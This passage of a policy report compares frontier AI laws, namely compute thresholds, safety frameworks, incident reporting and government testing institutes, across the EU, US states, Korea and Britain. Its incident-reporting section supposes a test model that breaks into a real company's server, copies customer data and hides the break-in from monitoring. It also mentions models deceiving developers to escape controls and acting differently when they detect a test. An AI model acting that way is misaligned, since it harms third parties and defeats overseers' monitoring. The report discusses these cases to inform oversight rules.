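The EU has the fullest set of designation rules. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, test results and the number of business users. A designated developer can ask for a new assessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list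 of the models with systemic risk.

Similarly, a draft of California's SB 53 told the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or developers well behind the leaders, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Covering those developers would still have required a new law. CSIS calls this slower than the EU's method but more democratic. That is a reasonable defence of the American approach, because a legislature may not want an official to decide alone who is subject to a law with million-dollar penalties. But the final text doesn't require the report or let an official make that decision.

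The duty to update the threshold became weaker with each American law that copied it. The federal order instructed a department to revise the conditions regularly. Under California's law, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, which legislators can ignore. In Illinois, an earlier bill, summarised in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, would have directed a state department to review the definitions and recommend updates. The law that passed only requires the emergency management agency to include any recommended changes in a yearly report that begins in January 2029. State legislatures thus took a provisional number from the federal order and wrote it into statutes that can change only through a new vote.

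Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. But the official text as amended in July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

### How many models are above each line?

CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which publishes estimates of training computation, tracked three models above 10^26 (Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Roughly six times as many models were therefore above the EU's threshold as above the American one. Schwab and colleagues note that Mistral and Cohere, the best-known developers in France and Canada, were both below 10^26 in estimated computation.

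The true numbers are probably higher, since outsiders cannot easily estimate how much computing power was used to train a model whose developer publishes no details. They should also rise quickly as chips improve. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

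South Korea's extra conditions may reduce the number of models its rules cover to zero. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model anywhere met its criteria, although Epoch's three models were all on the market by then. The ministry may have doubted the estimates, or it may have decided that newer models had overtaken these three and they were no longer cutting-edge. If the second explanation is right, a model can fall outside the Korean rules just by getting older, even if millions of people still use it.

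### What a training count misses

Newsom argued in his 2024 veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models may turn out to be just as dangerous. This is the basic objection to thresholds, and it also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

Distillation makes a small model more powerful by training it on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the computation. This became a political concern in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, although the earlier experiments behind it cost much more. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million. Legislators removed the clause, and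 CSIS thinks they probably saw that it would miss small models made powerful in other ways.

Better algorithms let a company match last year's ability with less computation, so a capable model can fall below a fixed threshold. Cheaper hardware pushes a growing number of ordinary models over it. The threshold can therefore become too strict and too lenient at the same time, and raising or lowering it would correct only one of these errors.

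Reasoning models are harder to cover with these thresholds. They work through a question in many steps before answering, so their performance depends partly on how much computation they use at that stage. Someone who has a model attempt a difficult problem a thousand times and keeps the best answer uses a thousand times the computation, but the training total does not change. The laws count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but none counts the computation used after training.

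Epoch lists three models above 10^26 operations, the newest from July 2025, and none of the stronger models from the following ten months. The list also lacks Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House in April 2026 to consider government checks before release. Mythos may well have used more than 10^26 operations, but outsiders cannot confirm it. Regulators relying on public estimates would have missed the model that worried them most, which is a good argument for making developers report the number of operations themselves, as the EU does.

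Kim and Omaar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a Korean-language paper for the think tank ITIF, argue that computing thresholds add to companies' administrative work without making them more accountable. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the EU's idea of systemic risk is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for how little anyone knows about these models. Carey's criticism applies less to the number, which is precise, than to the Commission's power to designate models below it, which developers may find hard to predict.

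### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds usually argue that they only decide which models deserve a closer look. The Commission's guidelines use the lower threshold of 10^23 operations this way. A model trained with 10^24 operations to turn speech into text is above the threshold and generates language, so it would at first seem to be general-purpose, but it does not count if it can only transcribe. A model below the threshold still counts if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

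A computing-power threshold can be crude because a developer wrongly caught at 10^25 has to send the Commission a notification with its arguments against the classification, which is a small burden for a company that has spent millions of dollars on training. The alternative, testing every model for dangerous abilities before deciding whether the law applies, would burden far more companies, including many small ones.

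The defence is much weaker for the copied thresholds, because it depends on a second review that can correct the threshold's result. South Korea's review can only exempt models above the threshold, not add models below it. The three American laws have no second review of the model, and their revenue test applies to the developer. If a company trained a model with 9 x 10^25 operations and found that it gave expert help with designing a virus, the Commission could treat it as a systemic risk, but none of the three state laws would apply to it.

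## Lists of catastrophic risks and the duty to publish a safety framework

Once a model crosses a computing-power threshold, its developer's main duty is usually to write a *safety framework*, a document that explains which dangers the company tests its models for, at what point it will act and what it will do. Several companies published one before any law required it.

### From company policy to summit pledge

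Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In these documents, the companies make conditional promises. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company will protect the model better against theft and misuse before going further. The British government encouraged the practice by asking leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

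On 30 October 2023 the G7 countries issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, talks that Japan had begun that May. In it, the G7 asks companies to look for risks such as help with weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, discrimination and threats to democracy.

Much of this list reappears in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which attributes it to "international approaches" without naming them. Both lists include the danger of a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Two drafters are very unlikely to have come up with the phrase "an entire domain activity" independently.

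In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme for the G7 code. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The shared format makes the answers easier to compare, but nobody audits them, and there is no penalty for not taking part.

The pledge that most resembles later law came from the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, so the pledge extended beyond allied countries. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety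 framework before the next summit, in France, and set thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable". A company that could not keep a risk below its threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments do not list specific dangers or include penalties.

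A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year. Quality was a bigger problem than publication. The update noted that there was no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable. CSIS cites a rating by the group SaferAI in which the best company scored 34 per cent for its risk management.

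### The EU code of practice

The AI Act describes only broadly what developers of models with systemic risk must do. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, nine of whom led the work on safety and security. One of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2022 paper predicting that parts of the AI Act would spread through company practice.

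Company practice also shaped the code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were already doing, and CSIS describes the overlap it found as large. The industry already had frameworks, so the easiest way for the experts to get companies to sign was to start from those.

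The code adds obligations that the Seoul pledge lacked. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) singles out the requirement to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find qualified experts. Even with these exceptions, the industry objected that the requirement went beyond the Act. Like the Seoul signatories, companies that sign the code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They set their own criteria but must justify them to the AI Office.

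The code's legal effect is limited. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies can show that they obey the Act in other ways. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its own text, which the institute also publishes. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, and have the same maximum as those for high-risk systems. In practice, the code is a guide for companies and the AI Office to what the Act's vague duties probably mean.

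### Three state laws

In 2025, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the new bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. It also drew on the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out several provisions of SB 1047, including safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and fines based on the cost of computation.

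The findings of the resulting law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. New York's law repeats this passage almost word for word.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law omits the Seoul pledge to hold back a dangerous model. It only requires the framework to describe how the company considers test results when deciding whether to release a model. A company that includes the pledge anyway must comply with it until it amends the framework, which it can do at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

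New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed too high a risk and required an outside review of safety plans. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced most of the Act's text with California's.

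New York improved on the Californian text in places. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator, funded by fees on the developers, oversees the law. New York also requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, whereas California asks how it "approaches" each one.

Illinois followed in July 2026. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists urged legislators there to help create a "de facto" national standard, which may explain why so much of the text is the same. Illinois also added a yearly independent audit, which the other two states had rejected. Under the text that the state senate passed, the company cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. However,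 the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is dangerous, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

| | Seoul pledge, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger threshold | Company, with government input "as appropriate" | Company, which must justify it to the AI Office | Company | Company | Company |
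| Published framework | Yes | Goes to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Promise to hold back a model if the risk is too high | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside check | Company explains its approach | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Company discloses any it used | Company discloses any it used | Yearly audit of compliance |
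| Whistleblower protection | No | Separate EU law | Yes | Removed | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | None | None under the code; the Act's fines apply | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California protects whistleblowers whose job includes dealing with the risk of serious incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. CSIS considers such protection an effective, cheap safeguard and calls its removal from New York's law a missed opportunity.

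### What counts as a catastrophe

| Danger | G7 code, 2023 | EU code, 2025 | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no person meaningfully oversees it |
| Loss of control | Self-copying models | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | Disinformation | Yes | No |
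| Harm to rights | Yes | Company must consider it | No |
| Minimum harm | None | None | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |

The American list closely matches what companies were already testing for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most company frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, and only a minority cover subjects such as large-scale discrimination. Several developers added manipulation to their frameworks in 2025, so on that danger their frameworks now go further than the state laws.

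CSIS reports that earlier bills required at least 100 deaths. The final text of SB 53 lowered the threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries, and New York and Illinois copied it. The damage threshold rose from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion. All the harm must come from a single incident, and a fall in share prices does not count as damage.

These conditions leave large gaps. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to shut down the computers of several hospitals, directing each step, and 60 patients die. The EU code would clearly treat this as cyber offence. The state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so they probably would not cover this one. The EU code would also cover a model that tricked a million people into not voting, but none of the three state laws would.

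A narrow list has advantages because companies know what they must test for and legislators from both parties can agree that biological weapons are dangerous. The EU's category of harm to fundamental rights is vaguer, and a company can consider it and conclude that its model poses no such risk at a systemic scale. But an allied government that copied the American definition would need another law for election interference, because the safety frameworks it required would not have to cover it.

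### Reporting an incident

In the EU, a developer that has signed the code reports to the AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities under a separate article of the Act. However, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that, since the Digital Omnibus, a provider that built its high-risk system on its own general-purpose model also reports to the AI Office. In California, companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

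| Event | EU code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if it also meets the test for death, injury or catastrophe | Same as California |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if from loss of control, stolen model weights or a catastrophe | 72 hours, on the same conditions |
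| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Physical injury only, on the same conditions | Same as California, within 72 hours |
| Model deceives its developer to escape controls, and catastrophic risk rises | No separate deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

*Model weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has the model. The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches comes from the code. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers the other harms but not these breaches, so a company that has not signed the code has more room to argue that it need not report one.

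Suppose a large developer tests the hacking skills of a model that it already sells in Europe and the United States. The developer tells the model to attack a simulated company, but an engineer has mistakenly connected the test network to the internet. The model breaks into the server of a real parcel company and copies 40,000 customer records before staff notice and stop it six hours later. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $400,000.

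Under the EU code, the developer would probably have to report this to the AI Office within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. It could argue that the breach was not serious, but the loss of customer records makes that difficult. Because of that loss, the break-in may also have infringed fundamental rights, which include data protection.

In California, the developer would have nothing to report. Nobody stole its model weights, nobody died or was injured, $400,000 is far below the $1 billion threshold, and the model did not deceive its developer. The same is true in New York and Illinois, which share the definition. The attorney general might still have a case if the developer's published framework promised to isolate such tests from the internet, because breaking its own framework is a violation.

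If the stolen passwords instead lead the model into a hospital network and a patient dies when equipment fails, the incident is a loss of control that caused a death. The company then has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in the other two states. In Europe it has ten days to report the death, but only two if the disruption to the hospital was serious enough. If nobody is hurt but the model hides the break-in from the developer's monitoring, all three states would require a report, provided the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations would not apply, because the developer designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception.

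In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps. They drew up eight criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response, applied them to ten incidents, and compared the results with the EU and Californian rules. Five incidents met the criteria for escalation, two met those for a lower-level alert, and three met neither. The comparison revealed weaknesses common to both sets of rules.

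- *Most triggers wait for harm.* A developer can see that someone has stolen its model or used it for help with a weapon, but usually cannot see what happens next. By contrast, countries must tell the World Health Organization about a single case of smallpox, even if nobody has died.
- *Nobody adds up small incidents.* At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. Each image might look minor alone. EU financial rules require banks to combine related computer failures that have the same cause, but the AI rules have no equivalent.
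- *Some thresholds are too vague and others too high.* Developers have no practical test for an infringement of fundamental rights, while California's figures exclude an attack that seriously harms 40 people.
- *Some harms have no start date.* OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. There is no single event to report, so Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies should report when the rate changes abnormally.

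Ten incidents are a small sample, and the team tested the laws against its own criteria. Wider triggers would also bring in many more reports, which a small state office might not be able to read. Still, the argument about stolen weights is persuasive because the developer knows about the theft immediately and reporting it takes very little effort. Legislators evidently saw some of the problem, since California's whistleblower chapter defines the same incident more broadly and counts theft that leads to property damage. The reporting duty, however, requires death or injury.

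Few other governments have such a rule. Schwab and colleagues recorded 27 provisions that require or recommend incident reports across their twenty jurisdictions, and 78 points where they confirmed that no rule existed. Britain and Australia each have more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI but only two on incidents.

### Should companies set their own thresholds?

Critics think a rule that lets a company decide what is too dangerous requires almost nothing of it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", whereas safety requires proof that a company can do what it promises. The law may encourage vagueness, since a company that makes a precise promise is easier to catch breaking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out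 that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company with the full set of duties.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. According to CSIS, the company acted as the Seoul signatories had promised, but no authority could have forced it to, and a competitor might have chosen differently.

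The opposing view is that nobody yet knows where to set the thresholds. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. Legislators who wrote a specific danger level into a statute in 2025 would probably have chosen badly, and the computing-power thresholds show how slowly statutes change. Publishing safety frameworks also lets outsiders compare companies, as SaferAI did.

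This second argument is a good reason to start with disclosure, but only if someone collects the evidence and uses it. California is poorly equipped to do this. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations concern which models and companies the law covers, not the list of dangers or the companies' thresholds. Starting in January 2027, the emergency office will publish anonymous summaries of incidents, but it would never hear about the break-in at the parcel company, the kind of near miss officials could learn most from.

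New York has done more to make learning possible. Its office can recommend any change to the law and, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, issue regulations. The EU also lets companies write their own criteria, but the AI Office sees the justification before a model goes on sale. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and order changes. Letting companies write their own thresholds is therefore much less of a problem where an official can reject them.

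Researchers could now compare the frameworks that companies published before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 to check whether the law is making them vaguer. If the promises have become less specific, the critics are right about the incentive.

### The federal proposals

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan brought the state template to Congress on 4 June 2026, when they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. As Dunne describes the draft, companies would report to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which would license the outside auditors. In return, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

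Trahan then wrote the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong about what appears to be an earlier version, reports that this version cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours and created a public register of frontier developers. It kept the states' term "critical safety incident" but redefined it so that three of the four triggers did not require harm. A rule like that might well cover the parcel company break-in.

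According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, none of which had become law. One is a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which none of the three state laws allows. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

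That last point matters most for Illinois's audits. California and New York let their officials accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of state reports. The text the Illinois senate passed lets a company follow federal law instead, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits. A federal law without that requirement would therefore leave the Illinois audits in place, unless Congress revived the June draft's ban on state laws.

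## Government AI testing institutes and their network

Companies set the danger levels in their own safety frameworks and run most of the tests themselves. A government that wants to check the results needs people who can test an AI model and a way to obtain the model, preferably before its release. Britain set up an institute for this in November 2023, and most of its close partners did the same within two years. Nearly all of these institutes depend on companies to share models voluntarily, and in September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to interrupt Britain's access to American models.

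### How the institute spread

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, building it from a taskforce created earlier that year. The United States announced an institute with the same name that week, so neither country could have copied a finished design from the other. Japan opened its own in February 2024, Singapore in May, and Canada and South Korea in November. France set one up in early 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025. The EU gave the work to its AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

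Most of the others took the British name, and they also share much of the design.

- *Technical staff.* Britain hired researchers from AI companies and universities, although it paid less than the private sector. AISI, as the British institute calls itself, has described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. The later institutes also employ specialists but have less money. Canada gave its institute C$50 million for five years, less than the British one receives in a single year.
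- *Advice without enforcement.* The institutes test models and report what they find, but they cannot fine a company or block a release.
- *Voluntary agreements.* The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The first governments to follow Britain in setting up an institute had little to learn from, because the British institute published its first test results in May 2024, three months after Japan's institute opened. Emulation explains their speed better than learning does, and officials encouraged it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement on cooperation between such institutes. Britain also often helped other countries set up theirs, according to *Britain's AI Assurance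 Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024 in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten were still members in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

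### Which members can demand a model

The British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give it that power. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but its government has not enacted any. The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*.

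The EU is the exception. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to determine whether the company complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Office can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

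The EU's power may not help much with testing before release. The Act's duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, so a company could argue that the AI Office cannot demand a model before it is released there. Before release, the AI Office relies mainly on the report that signatories of the code of practice must send it, which describes the model and the company's own tests.

South Korea requires developers of certain very large models to send the ministry documents about their safety measures, but not the models themselves. No other member of the network appears to have a power like the EU's.

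### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

| Date | Old name | New name | Change in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | More on crime and national security; bias and freedom of speech dropped |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Adds assessing rivals' models and opposing foreign regulation |
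| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Concentrates on the science of testing |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Almost none |

After the British change, the institute kept its main tests, which check whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

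The American change of June 2025 went further. NIST says the centre will concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It will also evaluate the AI systems of America's adversaries and look for hidden malicious behaviour in them. In 2026 it assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Because both companies publish their models' weights, the centre could test the models without anyone's permission. Britain needs an American company's cooperation to test that company's unreleased models.

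CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre can therefore help allies agree on how to test a model, but it has instructions to resist some of the rules they might base on the results. When the network published a list of agreed testing practices in February 2026, NIST (2026) promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

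The network now has a narrower purpose than some of its early supporters wanted. Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, urged members to seek agreement on safety practices, especially companies' safety frameworks. The members chose to focus on measurement instead. After a meeting in San Diego, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the network's new name and Britain's new role as its coordinator.

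Canada, Singapore and Australia still have an "AI Safety Institute". Australia chose the name nine months after Britain had abandoned it.

Renaming the institutes did not make any of them more independent. The British one is part of a government ministry. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News, officials at the American centre were asked in November to report informally to a White House office, and the request raised concerns about the centre's independence.

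### Shared software

The institutes' testing methods have converged more than their powers, mainly through Inspect, a program that the British institute released in May 2024 for anyone to use and modify. An institute can use it to measure, for example, how well a model answers university chemistry questions.

1. It gives Inspect a set of questions, with the correct answers or a guide to grading them.
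2. It chooses how the model should work on them, for example by reasoning step by step or by using a calculator.
3. It chooses a scoring method. Inspect can compare each answer with the correct one or ask a second model to grade it.
4. Inspect runs the test and saves a log of the questions, answers and settings.

An institute in Tokyo can then run the same files on another model, or on the same model to check the result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect, and so do independent evaluators, some of them in the United States. Singapore has its own open-source tool, Moonshot.

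Safeguards can transfer more reliably through software than through statutes. Inspect keeps logs by default, so an institute that adopts it gets the records an outsider would need to check its work, even if nobody there thought to ask for them.

### Why the same model gets different scores

The network has run three joint testing exercises, mainly to find out why institutes get different results.

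In the network's first joint testing exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured academic knowledge, the ability to answer from a given text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. Small differences in method changed the scores, as did the techniques that institutes used to reduce the computing resources needed to run such a large model.

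The second exercise, which Singapore led in early 2025, tested whether two models stayed safe in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and attempts to get around a model's protections. The protections varied by language and type of harm. Models used to grade the responses did not always agree with human reviewers. Literal translation also caused problems, since a prompt about a local fraud may make no sense in another country.

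The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The exercise was mainly meant to study testing methods, not to rank models. The published lists of participants in the language and agent exercises include every network member except the United States.

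Institutes can report different results for the same model because they allow it different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 20 per cent of its attempts. An institute that gives it one attempt reports a 20 per cent success rate. Another gives it ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so the second institute reports 89 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw only the figures might think they described different models.

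### The July 2026 guidance

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run automated tests, in which software grades the answers. *Best Practice* advises them to decide exactly what they want to measure before they start, and to avoid tests so easy that all the leading models get similar high scores. It also advises them to keep full logs and read some of them, because a model may find the answers online or behave differently when it notices signs of a test.

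The most specific advice concerns *capability elicitation*, which means adjusting the prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can. An evaluator who makes these adjustments on the questions used for the final score will overstate the model's ability, so the network recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use four for first experiments, 150 for adjustments and 46 for the final score.

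A result from 46 questions is imprecise. If a model answers half of them correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, which could hide a large difference between two models. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

The guidance builds mainly on a draft by the American standards agency NIST and refers readers to the British institute's blog posts and a Singaporean handbook for more detail. The ideas in this field therefore come mostly from three members. Other members also contributed, and the Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes published posts on questions the network had left open in February, such as how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

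The guidance does not cover the tests that matter most for catastrophic risks: attempts to break a model's protections, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous that they could not do with an internet search. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every recommendation, get the same score on a biology test and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release. The members plan to work on agents next.

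The British and American institutes have worked together more closely than the network as a whole. In June 2024 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute under an agreement the two had signed that April. In November they published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of the same model. They ran separate but complementary tests on biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. In December they published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. The institutes have continued to work together since both changed their names. NIST lists another joint evaluation from 2026, and the two have written a paper on how to analyse test logs.

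### The 2026 dispute over access

The American government began to control access to new models in June 2026 because it feared they could be used for hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to test advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The order asked companies to show powerful models to the government before release.

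Ten days later the Commerce Department used a stronger tool, export controls. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the department's order led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to Bloomberg, the government had barred the company from releasing them to any foreign national. Anthropic withdrew them for all users, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July.

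Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, CNBC reported that the government also decided which organisations got early access to the two companies' models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

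The White House completed the testing framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The review covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret. After the non-profit Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In November, the government declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

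Britain lost access to new American models in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so the British institute did not receive it. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this the next day.

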